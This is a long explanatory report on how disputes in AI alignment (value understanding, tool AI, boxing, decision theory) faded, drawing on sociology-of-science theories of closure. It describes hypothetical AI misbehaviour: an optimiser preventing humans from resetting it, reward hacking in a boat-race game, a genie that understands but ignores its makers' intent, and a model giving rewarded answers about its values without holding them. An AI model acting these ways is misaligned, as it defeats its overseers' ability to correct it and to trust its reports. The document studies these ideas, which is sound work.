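# Settled and faded disputes in AI alignment, and how they ended

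## How alignment was argued about before and after language models

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as the people who build and use them intend. Most recorded failures are modest, such as a game-playing program that piles up points and never finishes the race. The field's founders worried about a larger failure, in which a system far more capable than any human pursues an outcome nobody wanted. They began writing about it around 2000, more than twenty years before ChatGPT, so they had to argue about machines that did not exist. Several questions that once divided them have since dropped out of discussion, including whether an AI would understand human values and whether people could keep one contained. The subject of those arguments depends a good deal on who was arguing and what kind of machine they had in mind.

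### The parties

The oldest party is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they wanted to speed up AI development because, as MIRI later explained, they assumed that greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what it then called "the Friendly AI problem". The word "alignment" came into use more than a decade later. The change may have been less clear-cut than these dates suggest, since according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which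 included both the later concern and the original ambition.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. AI was not its main focus at first, and Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the staff spent much of the early years on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), the fullest statement of the case for worrying about AI. While he was writing it, the institute held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired its first technical safety researchers.

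Much of the argument took place on blogs. FHI helped to start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. The forum LessWrong grew out of that blog and Yudkowsky's long series of posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Posts and comment threads largely filled the role that journals fill in other fields. This made the discussion quick and open to anyone, but outsiders had trouble finding the whole argument in one place.

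Holden Karnofsky, one such outsider, was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. He first raised his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, in a conversation documented in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute and explained why at length. He thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause, but he objected to the institute and its reasoning. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that he generally found the complaints either correct or, where mistaken, not yet clearly answered in writing.

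Most academic AI researchers stayed out of the early debate about AI risk. Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at FHI, said in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) that, in his experience, a large share of machine learning researchers disliked the arguments when they encountered them, but few wrote down where they thought the mistake lay. Some academics did argue for concern, notably Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who helped develop the case.

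### The machine they had in mind

Karnofsky summarised the institute's view as a chain of steps, which is a fair guide to what most arguments of the period assumed. In the next 20 to 100 years, someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably act to maximise a utility function. It will be so much more powerful than people that it can reshape the world to suit that function, and nobody will be able to stop it. Humans value only a tiny subset of the things a machine could pursue, so the result will be disastrous unless somebody designs the function with great care.

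A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Take a machine in charge of heating one room, and let its utility be minus the number of degrees by which the room misses 68°F. At 68 degrees the utility is 0, and at 60 it is −8. An optimiser is a process that searches the available options for the one that scores highest. Where the results of an action are uncertain, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products, which gives the expected utility. Suppose that the ordinary heating keeps the room at 68 with probability 0.99, and that in the remaining cases a power cut lets it fall to 48. Then the expected utility is

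0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−20) = −0.2.

A backup generator that cuts the chance of failure to one in a thousand raises this to −0.02. The function has no term for the generator's price, its noise, or what the homeowner would like, so the optimiser picks the generator.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, also uses the example of a thermostat in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace describes a spectrum that starts with an ordinary thermostat. Further along is one that also opens and closes the windows intelligently. Towards the far end is a system that takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, from upgrading the house to buying research to building a vast mining empire.

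A superintelligence is a system much more capable than the cleverest humans at practically every task that matters. The classic worry is about a superintelligence with a carelessly written function. The heating optimiser with modest abilities buys a generator. With superhuman abilities, it could also make sure that nobody can ever turn the dial down. Self-protection follows from the function even though nobody wrote it in, because a room that someone has reset to 60 scores −8.

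Philosophers call the two ideas at work here the instrumental convergence thesis and the orthogonality thesis. The first, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, is that subgoals such as staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for a wide variety of final goals. The second is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Without the second thesis, one could hope, as MIRI's founders did in 2000, that a clever enough machine would turn out to be good. Neither thesis covers every case. Grace points out that a machine may have no reason to seek control of everything if its utility function is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future.

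Garfinkel also laid out the argument that AI might go from human level to far beyond it quickly. Once a program as capable as a person exists, its owners can run it on more computing power or let it rewrite its own code. If the new code makes it better at AI research, it can then improve itself again. Garfinkel thought this argument often rested on a further assumption, which he called the "brain in a box", a phrase borrowed from Yudkowsky. On this assumption, AI changes the world rather little until a single machine with roughly human abilities emerges over perhaps a month or even a day.

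Much of MIRI's early work makes most sense if the first dangerous system arrives suddenly and alone. Its designers would then have no smaller failures to learn from, and would have to get the utility function right on paper before switching the machine on. If years of lesser systems came first, people would probably have seen milder versions of the same faults and might have done something about them.

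Karnofsky agreed that a superintelligent maximiser would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI's above 90 per cent, even if the institute built the maximiser with a "Friendly" function and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. But he disputed that advanced AI had to be a maximiser. He complained that this seemed to be "simply assumed", when hardly any existing software worked that way.

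### From designed systems to trained ones

No designer wrote a utility function for the systems that companies sell today. These systems rest on deep learning, in which a model learns from data how to do a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which someone writes the program's instructions by hand. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does a little better next time. Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but the network picks up by itself the patterns it relies on, and people often cannot say what those patterns are.

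A large language model is a network of this kind that developers train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the first half of a letter of complaint, it has to assign a high probability to the words that follow. Doing this well across billions of examples requires a good deal of grammar and fact, and some grasp of what people who write such letters tend to want. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

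Post-training makes a language model useful. Developers may first train the model further on a smaller set of good examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which of the model's answers people preferred. For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program instead of people to check whether an answer is right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers.

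The last addition is scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser, and keep working towards a goal over many steps. A model with scaffolding is called an AI agent. Two examples are ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, which writes and runs computer programs.

In the older arguments, the danger was that someone would write down the wrong function. Grace suspects that the plan in 2009 looked rather like a person trying to list human values from memory, who might leave one out. With trained systems, the danger is in the training, and Bales and colleagues describe two ways it can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one case, they rewarded a system for its score in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to steer in circles that kept earning points instead of trying to win. Or the reward may be fine, but the system may still learn a habit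 that fails elsewhere. Another system, trained to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, learned to collect shields and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

Language models also reopened the question of whether a capable AI has goals of its own, which the older picture had settled by definition. A reward is a number that an algorithm uses to change the weights, so the finished system need not want the reward or contain anything like a utility function. Grace argues that no physical computer can maximise utility exactly, so every real system is at best an approximation. In August 2022 she guessed that training produced something nearer to a bundle of reflexes, but she limited that guess to the systems of the time. Bales and colleagues also report the opposite argument, that pursuing goals is so useful for complicated tasks that it may emerge in training without anyone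 intending it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to finish long tasks looks more like the machine of the early arguments than a base model does, so the older picture is not simply out of date.

Garfinkel recalled that *Superintelligence* spends only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning in its chapter on giving goals to AI systems. But when Bostrom published the book in 2014, it was far from obvious which technique would become dominant.

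By the time language models were good enough to test the old claims, some of the organisations in the original disputes had changed course or closed. MIRI worked mainly on mathematical foundations from 2013, tried a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017, and concluded in 2020 that this programme had largely failed. After ChatGPT it focused mainly on policy and public communication, and it now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. 404 Media reported in *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024) that FHI's staff blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020.

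### Four disputes that went quiet

Nobody announced the end of any of these arguments, so the dates are rough.

- From the early 2000s people argued over whether an AI would understand human values, and the question mostly went quiet after 2023, when anyone could put a moral problem to a chatbot and get a sensible reply.
- Whether advanced AI could remain a tool, which works out what might be done and leaves the doing to people, was at its most contentious in 2011 and 2012 and faded in the early 2020s as companies turned to agents.
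- The argument over boxing, which means limiting an AI's channels to the outside world so that it cannot do harm, ran from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s and had little life left once companies began connecting their models to the internet in about 2023.
- Acausal decision theory, on which a choice can be justified by outcomes that it is correlated with or logically linked to but does not cause, drew most interest between about 2009 and the late 2010s and lost its place in alignment research in the years after 2020.

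Each of the four contained several claims, and people arguing about one claim often had another in mind. In his case for tools, for example, Karnofsky held that developers could build a highly capable AI that only gives advice, that such a system would be much safer than an agent, and that ordinary software development would tend to produce it anyway. The spread of commercial agents is strong evidence against the last claim but offers very little evidence about whether he was right on safety.

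## What it means for a dispute to close

Scholars who study science call the end of a controversy its closure. Much of their vocabulary comes from a US project that ran from 1978 to 1982, in which more than thirty researchers studied how controversies over science and technology end. H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan edited the resulting book, *Scientific Controversies* (1987). Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, compares the book's main schemes and applies them to the century-long argument over saccharin's safety.

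Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, warned that the word "closure" blurs an important difference, because people use it both when someone has found the final answer and when the arguing stopped well short of one. He therefore treated closure as an outcome, the termination of a controversy, and asked separately which processes lead to it. The alignment disputes call for an equally broad sense, so closure here means the end of active dispute over a question, whatever ended it and whether or not the answer is right.

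It also matters who took part in the dispute. The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin, another contributor, held that a scientific controversy exists only when substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. The alignment disputes barely qualify by that standard, since most academic AI researchers never joined in. But often only a few researchers argue over a problem. The sociologist Harry Collins called this group the "core-set", and Rudwick (2016), in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, counts about a dozen people in the core-set of a famous geological dispute. A question can close for a group that small while most of the field has no opinion on it.

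### Kinds of ending

McMullin distinguished three endings by their cause. A controversy reaches resolution when epistemic factors end it, meaning factors that bear on what is true, such as observations. It reaches closure, a term he used much more narrowly than Beauchamp, when non-epistemic factors such as a new law end it. It ends in abandonment when everyone involved lets it drop, often because they die. Vallverdú's example of abandonment is the quarrel between the anatomists Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi. Death ended their quarrel, but the example is awkward because later evidence settled the question in favor of Cajal's view that nerve cells are separate units.

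The dispute over whether saccharin is harmful is a clearer example of one that ended for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1907 Harvey Wiley, the leading toxicologist in the United States, told President Theodore Roosevelt that the sweetener was harmful. Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him every day, replied that "Anybody who says saccharin is injurious to health is an idiot", and saccharin went on sale over Wiley's objections. European governments that had banned it allowed it during both world wars because sugar was scarce, and banned it again between the wars.

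Beauchamp's list, as Vallverdú reports it, has five kinds of closure:

- In sound argument closure, one side produces an argument that rationally settles the matter.
- In consensus closure, several of the parties accept that the results so far are good enough to stop, although no argument is conclusive.
- In procedural closure, the controversy counts as over once someone has completed a procedure designed in advance for ending it.
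- In natural death closure, people drift away to newer problems and leave the old one unsolved.
- In negotiation closure, the parties agree on an ending that suits their interests, intellectual and social.

Beauchamp's types of closure partly match McMullin's. Sound argument closure is McMullin's resolution, natural death is his abandonment, and negotiation is one way for non-epistemic factors to end a controversy. Consensus and procedure have no fixed place in McMullin's scheme. Suppose an expert panel follows an agreed procedure and declares a food additive safe. McMullin would call the result resolution if the panel weighed good studies, and closure if its members were protecting an industry. The schemes conflict because McMullin sorts endings by their causes, whereas Beauchamp sorts them partly by their form. Agreement among experts, for example, is a form that can come from evidence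 or from fatigue. Even the line between epistemic and non-epistemic causes is hard to draw, and McMullin added a middle category for reasons that scientists act on but have not yet officially recognised as scientific.

Vallverdú adds a kind of closure that can look like sound argument. In 1969 the United States banned cyclamate, another sweetener, after its Food and Drug Administration linked it to cancer. Within 72 hours, authorities in Sweden and Finland were preparing to do the same without having run any tests. To someone counting countries, expert agreement would have seemed to be growing, but it all rested on one agency's results.

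Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, studied technology as well as science and drew two further mechanisms from the history of the bicycle. One is rhetorical closure, which *The Social Construction of Technology* describes as somebody declaring that no problems remain and that the design needs no more work. Early bicycles were dangerous, and makers advertised improved safety features. The lecture notes *The Social Construction* raise the question of whether anyone in such cases had solved the problem or people had merely come to think so.

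The other mechanism is closure by redefining the problem. John Boyd Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. Then riders with air tyres began to win races, and soon no serious racer would compete on anything else. Pinch and Bijker conclude that the sporting cyclists and the general public accepted the tyre as the answer to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible, without being convinced about vibration. They add that this ending was not inevitable, since a critic could have replied that speed is not the most important quality in a bicycle, or that a race track is a poor guide to ordinary roads. The engineers accepted the tyre separately, so closure happened group by group. Pinch and Bijker examined only these two mechanisms and did not claim that the list was complete.

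Redefinition and natural death are easy to confuse, because in both cases people turn to a new question without having answered the old one. After a natural death they know that the old question is still open, whereas after a redefinition they tend to believe it is settled. Sometimes they are right, since, as Vallverdú notes, a controversy may have rested on a badly posed question, and showing this is progress. The air tyre is different, because the original question about vibration was a good one.

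### Two cases from geology

The Devonian controversy began in the 1830s, when the English geologist Henry De la Beche reported finding fossils typical of the Coal formation in far older rocks. Geologists matched strata between regions by assuming that the same formation contains the same fossils everywhere, so the report threatened their method. It also threatened a good deal of money, because coal powered the Industrial Revolution. Charles Lyell and Roderick Murchison, two other leading geologists, immediately questioned the report's reliability. The argument lasted about eight years.

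At first, the rocks seemed either to be very old, with surprising fossils, or to belong with the Coal. Rudwick traced the participants' positions month by month through their letters and notebooks. He found that each side made concessions under pressure from the other until a third interpretation emerged that neither had foreseen. It placed a distinct period, now called the Devonian, between the Silurian and the later Coal. This interpretation took elements from both camps, but Rudwick denies that it was merely a compromise. All but a couple of the core-set accepted it, and the dissidents also disagreed with each other.

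Under McMullin's scheme this is resolution, and under Beauchamp's it is closure by sound argument. Neither label identifies a winner, and Rudwick thinks it is a mistake to ask who won, because the answer that closed the dispute was new knowledge that nobody had defended at the start. An old dispute about AI could end the same way, so it is worth checking whether both original camps were wrong before crediting one of them.

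The dispute over continental drift closed twice. Starting in 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. He pointed to coastlines that fit together and to similar rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, especially in the United States, and by the 1930s many considered the matter closed. They objected mainly that no known force could drive a continent through the ocean floor, and the forces Wegener suggested were indeed far too weak.

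The question reopened after the Second World War, when ships surveying the magnetism of the sea bed found long stripes of rock with alternating magnetic direction. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and then moves outwards on both sides. Because the field reverses from time to time, this should produce matching stripes on either side of a ridge, and better surveys showed that it did. By the end of the 1960s most geologists accepted that continents move, although as parts of larger plates rather than by ploughing through the sea floor as Wegener had imagined.

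A historian writing in 1935 would have had good reason to classify the rejection of continental drift as closure by sound argument, because competent people had raised a scientific objection that was partly correct. The typologies are useful for describing how a dispute ended, but a label such as "resolution" is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever applies it.

### Four routes to closure

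No court or agency ruled on any of the alignment disputes, and the parties never negotiated a settlement, so several of these categories barely apply. That leaves four ways for a dispute to close. In closure by evidence, observations or proofs favour one side's claim. In closure by reframing, people replace the question with one they consider the real question. In closure by product trends, companies build and sell one kind of system, which makes the alternative look moot. In abandonment, people lose interest and stop working on the question without answering it.

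| Route | McMullin | Beauchamp | Pinch and Bijker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Resolution | Sound argument, and consensus where results produced it | No separate category |
| Reframing | Resolution if the old question was confused, otherwise unclear | Closest to natural death | Redefining the problem |
| Product trends | Closure by non-epistemic factors | No separate category | Closest to rhetorical closure |
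| Loss of interest | Abandonment | Natural death | No separate category |

The fit is rough, especially for rhetorical closure, which can go with any of the four routes. People may declare a problem solved because of an experiment, a sales figure or boredom. A dispute that contains several claims can also take several routes at once.

Product trends need their own category because companies make the thing under dispute. The rocks of Devon stayed the same whatever geologists decided about them, but bicycles changed. According to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the safety bicycle took nineteen years to reach the form people came to take for granted, with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres. By then the older bicycle with its huge front wheel was falling out of use.

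Suppose a cyclist in the 1880s claims that shops will still be selling the high-wheeler in twenty years, and that it gives a smoother ride than a low bicycle on a bad road. Shops then stop stocking it, so the forecast was wrong. The claim about the ride is about as well supported as before, but it is harder to check because there are fewer high-wheelers to try. Onlookers may well think both claims have been refuted.

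This effect is probably stronger in AI, since only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable systems. If they all choose the same design, researchers will learn a great deal about its faults but very little about those of the design nobody built. Suppliers may also encourage the feeling that a dispute is settled. *Combining social shaping of technology and communicative action theory* (Pozzebon, Titah and Pinsonneault, 2006) describes fashions in business computing as a kind of rhetorical closure that suppliers, consultants and managers create together, sometimes with poor results for the organisations involved.

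Sales carry some information about quality. Women and elderly men had avoided high-wheelers as unsafe, and Rosen counts them among the groups whose acceptance made the safety bicycle standard, so its success is some evidence that it was safer. Buyers are much better placed to notice a harm that falls on them soon after the purchase than one that falls on other people or appears only in a later, more powerful version of the product.

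### Three tests of soundness

A closure is sound if its cause bears on the truth of the claim that people originally disputed. Soundness is different from being right. A sound closure may rest on good evidence that later turns out to mislead, and an unsound one may happen to land on the truth. The three tests below are this report's own:

1. Is the claim that closed the claim that people disputed?
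2. Would the closing event have been unlikely had the other side been right?
3. Has the closure survived later events?

The rejection of continental drift shows why it is important to check first that the claim being refuted is the one in dispute. Wegener's critics had a strong case that the forces he proposed could not move a continent, but the dispute was about whether the continents had moved. Geologists could investigate whether Africa and South America had once touched without knowing what had moved them apart. Many people thought that by ruling out Wegener's mechanism, the critics had also ruled out the movement.

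Matching claims are not enough, because the closing event may have been likely on either view. Call the views A and B, and suppose that someone finds them equally credible to begin with. An event then happens that had a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.8 if B is true. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is its prior probability times the chance of the event under A, divided by the total chance of the event:

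(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

Belief in A has moved from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. The supporters of A predicted the event and it came true, which may feel like a victory, but the supporters of B mostly expected it too. Now change one number, so that the event had a probability of only 0.1 under B:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

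The event was equally likely under view A in both cases, but much less likely under view B in the strong case. How much the event should change someone's mind depends on the ratio of its probability under A to its probability under B, which is 1.125 in the weak case and 9 in the strong one. Someone who starts out giving A a 10 per cent chance ends at about 11 per cent after the weak event and 50 per cent after the strong one.

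Weak evidence can add up. Nineteen independent events, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would take a person from even odds to just over 90 per cent. But this result depends heavily on the events being independent, as the cyclamate ban shows. If nineteen governments copy one agency, or nineteen companies copy one successful product, they should count as closer to one event.

In the drift case, the lack of a known mechanism looks like weak evidence against movement. Nobody in the 1920s understood the Earth's interior well, so geologists would probably have lacked a mechanism even if the continents had moved. The mirrored stripes were much stronger evidence for movement, because if the sea floor had always stayed put, there would have been little reason to expect the pattern on one side of a ridge to match the other. The numbers above are only illustrations, since nobody can put exact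 probabilities on these things, but the difference between the two cases is clear without them.

Judging such probabilities after the event is risky, because outcomes often seem predictable in hindsight. Predictions written down beforehand help a good deal. They also help show whether a research programme is "degenerating", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for one whose supporters keep adjusting it to fit results it failed to predict.

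Whether a closure has survived later events is partly a check on the other two answers, since the people who gave them may have been mistaken. Survival is weak evidence if nothing could have overturned the closure. The rejection of continental drift lasted about thirty years, but for most of that time nobody had a detailed magnetic map of the ocean floor. The Devonian settlement was tested more severely. Geologists carried the argument from Britain to continental Europe, Russia and North America, where unfamiliar rocks could have contradicted it, and the consensus still holds. An abandoned question may go undisputed for decades simply because nobody returns to it.

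The tests fit the continental drift case suspiciously well, since anyone devising them today knows how it ended. Still, a geologist in 1930 could have noticed that the critics were attacking a mechanism, and that ignorance of mechanisms was normal at the time. That would have justified leaving the question open, though not accepting Wegener's answer.

### Whether evidence can close a dispute at all

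Some sociologists of science would object that "closure by evidence" does not happen. *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making* (Martin and Richards, 1995) sets out four rival accounts of why controversies end. Positivists credit superior knowledge, and look for social causes only when a controversy continues after the evidence has settled it. A second school explains closure by which group had the most money, allies and official backing, and a third by dominant structures such as a profession or an industry. Constructivists, who challenge the idea most directly, hold that closure results from the pressures and constraints of the community that judges the claims, including its accepted beliefs and interests, rather than from rigorous testing.

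Collins gave this position its best-known argument, from a study of gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected waves much stronger than theorists thought possible. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors were no good. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether strong waves are reaching the Earth, which is what the detectors were supposed to find out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. If he is right, more experiments cannot break it, because each one raises the same doubt. Physicists have to break it some other way, for instance by deciding whose work they trust.

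The end of the dispute over vitamin C and cancer can be explained in two ways. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer, but two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. In the positivist account that Martin and Richards sketch, the trials refuted Pauling. In their constructivist account, the Mayo researchers designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug ought to work, and the dispute ended because the profession denied Pauling a platform and blocked further trials. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a profession may silence a critic who is also mistaken.

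Allan Franklin, a philosopher and former physicist, answered the regress by pointing out that physicists can calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial pulse of known energy and seeing whether it responds. When they did this, Weber's method of analysis picked up the pulses less well than his critics' methods did. Weber's work also contained ordinary mistakes. He had reported that his detector and one at another laboratory registered signals at the same moments, but the two sets of records used different time zones, and the signals were about four hours apart. Collins replied that it takes a judgement to treat an artificial pulse as a fair substitute for a gravitational wave. That is true, but physicists can argue about whether the substitute is fair without first agreeing on whether Weber had found anything. This gives them a way out of the regress, though it may not be guaranteed to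 work.

In 2015 the LIGO observatory in the United States detected gravitational waves, but they were enormously weaker than the ones Weber had claimed. The detection did not reopen the dispute that closed in the 1970s, which was about strong waves. Nobody in that dispute had needed to deny that gravitational waves exist.

The length of a dispute is a poor measure of whether evidence matters. *Resolving a Controversy* examines a twenty-year dispute in physical organic chemistry and rejects the inference that its length showed appeals to evidence to be futile. The geologists Rudwick studied used every rhetorical advantage they could find, and they changed their minds after hearing arguments in conversation as well as after seeing rocks in the field. Rudwick concludes that the Devonian period was both a social construction and a discovery. He compares scientific knowledge to maps. A map of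 the London Underground and a street map of London follow different conventions that people invented, but each can be accurate or inaccurate.

The constructivists are right that evidence never closes a dispute by itself, since someone has to collect it and others have to trust it enough to change their minds. The test of likelihood is compatible with this. The closing event passes the test if it would have been surprising had the losing side been right, even if vanity and friendship also influenced the people who acted on it.

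The regress remains a problem where nobody can independently check the instrument, and AI alignment has such cases. Suppose a language model gives kind and sensible answers to a questionnaire about its values. It may have those values, or it may have learned which answers people reward. To check the questionnaire, researchers would already need to know some model's real goals. The nearest equivalent of Franklin's artificial pulse would be to plant a known goal in a model and see whether the questionnaire detects it. Even then, critics could ask, as Collins did about the pulse, whether a planted goal is enough like one that arises by itself.

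## Early claims about AI and human values: understanding, specifying, caring

Writers on AI risk knew in the 2000s that a machine might know which answers people approve of without sharing their values, but they often discussed this together with a different difficulty, that of telling a machine what to value in the first place. Their texts contain three separate claims:

- An AI would fail to understand human values. Understanding them means being able to predict what people would approve of or intend.
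- People could not specify those values for an AI. Specifying them, which MIRI also called value identification, means obtaining a usable function or procedure that tells good outcomes from bad ones.
- An AI that understood human values would still not care about them. Caring means that those values are the goals that in fact steer the system's actions.

A care-home robot could understand that a resident would hate to spend the day sedated, and sedate her anyway because its goal is a quiet ward. Its makers could specify an excellent way to score each day, with sedation scoring badly, and find that training has given the robot some other goal, such as avoiding complaints. A robot could also care about what the residents want but misunderstand it, and wake them all at five because it wrongly thinks they enjoy the dawn.

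Understanding can also exist without specification. The robot may know what the residents value while its makers have no way to use that knowledge, since it could lie to them or stay silent. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) uses this distinction to argue that GPT-4 made specification look easier than MIRI had expected.

### What the early texts claimed

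The best-known early text is about specification. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary, mindless device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, the odds that a fair coin ends up tails are 99 to 1.

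Suppose the user is in a wheelchair and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump cannot take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he adds a term against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He wanted her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and preferably the family dog alive too, but each patch rules out only one of the ways the rescue can go wrong.

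Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He granted that a finite description could cover all the judgements a person would make, but thought it would be long. The Pump has no mind, so the story cannot show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand the request, though people were still arguing about that reading many years later.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reached the same conclusion about specification in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which surveyed moral psychology and the neuroscience of choice and found human values complex and difficult to specify. MIRI's ideal, in a definition that Barnett quotes, was a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. Nobody expected to write such a function by hand. Taylor et al. (2016) therefore paired value specification with a second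 line of research, called "error tolerance", which aims at systems that avoid large side effects even when their objective is somewhat wrong.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated the problem with Disney's *Fantasia* in a talk at Google, which he published as *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares's slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, give the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full, which leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. If the broom is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full, and another bucket would raise this to 99.99 per cent, fetching it adds 0.0009 to the broom's expected utility. The broom fetches the bucket because a wet floor does not reduce its utility.

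Soares also made a claim about caring in the talk. He thought the critical work was to build a process that learns the right objective and to make sure that the part of the system that searches for high-scoring actions is connected to that objective. If that connection fails, designers may specify human values correctly and still build a machine that pursues something else.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made the point about caring in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was answering people who thought an intelligent system would automatically be safe. They said a superintelligence told to be friendly would either understand the instruction or be too stupid to do much harm. Bensinger agreed that it would understand, probably better than its makers did. But he argued that the makers have to write the goals of an early version, which he called the seed, before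 any machine is clever enough to explain to them what "friendly" means. The seed then improves itself while keeping those goals. By the time the system understands what its makers intended, it has other goals and no reason to change them.

As Barnett points out, this genie cares a great deal about the function its makers gave it. It is indifferent to their intentions because they wrote the function badly, so Bensinger's argument about caring depends on the claim about specification. It would be a separate case if the makers had the right function but training gave the system a different goal.

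Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem*, first released by MIRI in January 2015 and revised in 2016, also assumes that a superintelligent system can understand what its makers want. Soares imagines a system whose task is to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The system may well work out that its makers did not want this, but that knowledge does not compel it to stop. MIRI's technical agenda makes the same point, citing chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and compares the system to humans, who have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but have not therefore decided that contraceptives are abhorrent.

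Soares's proposed remedy was to have the machine learn values from examples, much as a program can learn to recognise cats although nobody can write down the rule. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, traces the formal version to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. The machine keeps several candidate utility functions, gives each a probability, and takes the action with the best weighted average. Say the care robot is 90 per cent sure that residents want quiet above all, in which case sedating them scores 10, and gives a 10 per cent chance to their wanting to be awake, in which case it scores −100. Sedation then has an expected value of

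0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

The robot leaves them alone if doing so scores 0 either way. Sotala objected that the scheme gives no way to tell whether any of the candidate functions is correct. Soares also expected that a good model of people would not be enough, because safely extracting their preferences from it would be hard.

A plain statement that an AI would not understand human values is much harder to find. The nearest is probably *Value is Complex and Fragile*, an introductory text from 2012. It describes a man in Oxford who asked a remote assistant in India to find him a bicycle that day. Her first list included bikes from all over the world. As he added conditions, she offered expensive local bikes, then children's bikes, then bikes in need of repair. The text argues that humans usually do better because they evolved alike, but that a mind with a different architecture "won't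 share our common sense" and would not know what not to do. It also says that an AI with a complete map of someone's brain could in principle compute that person's judgements, so even this text does not make the claim firmly.

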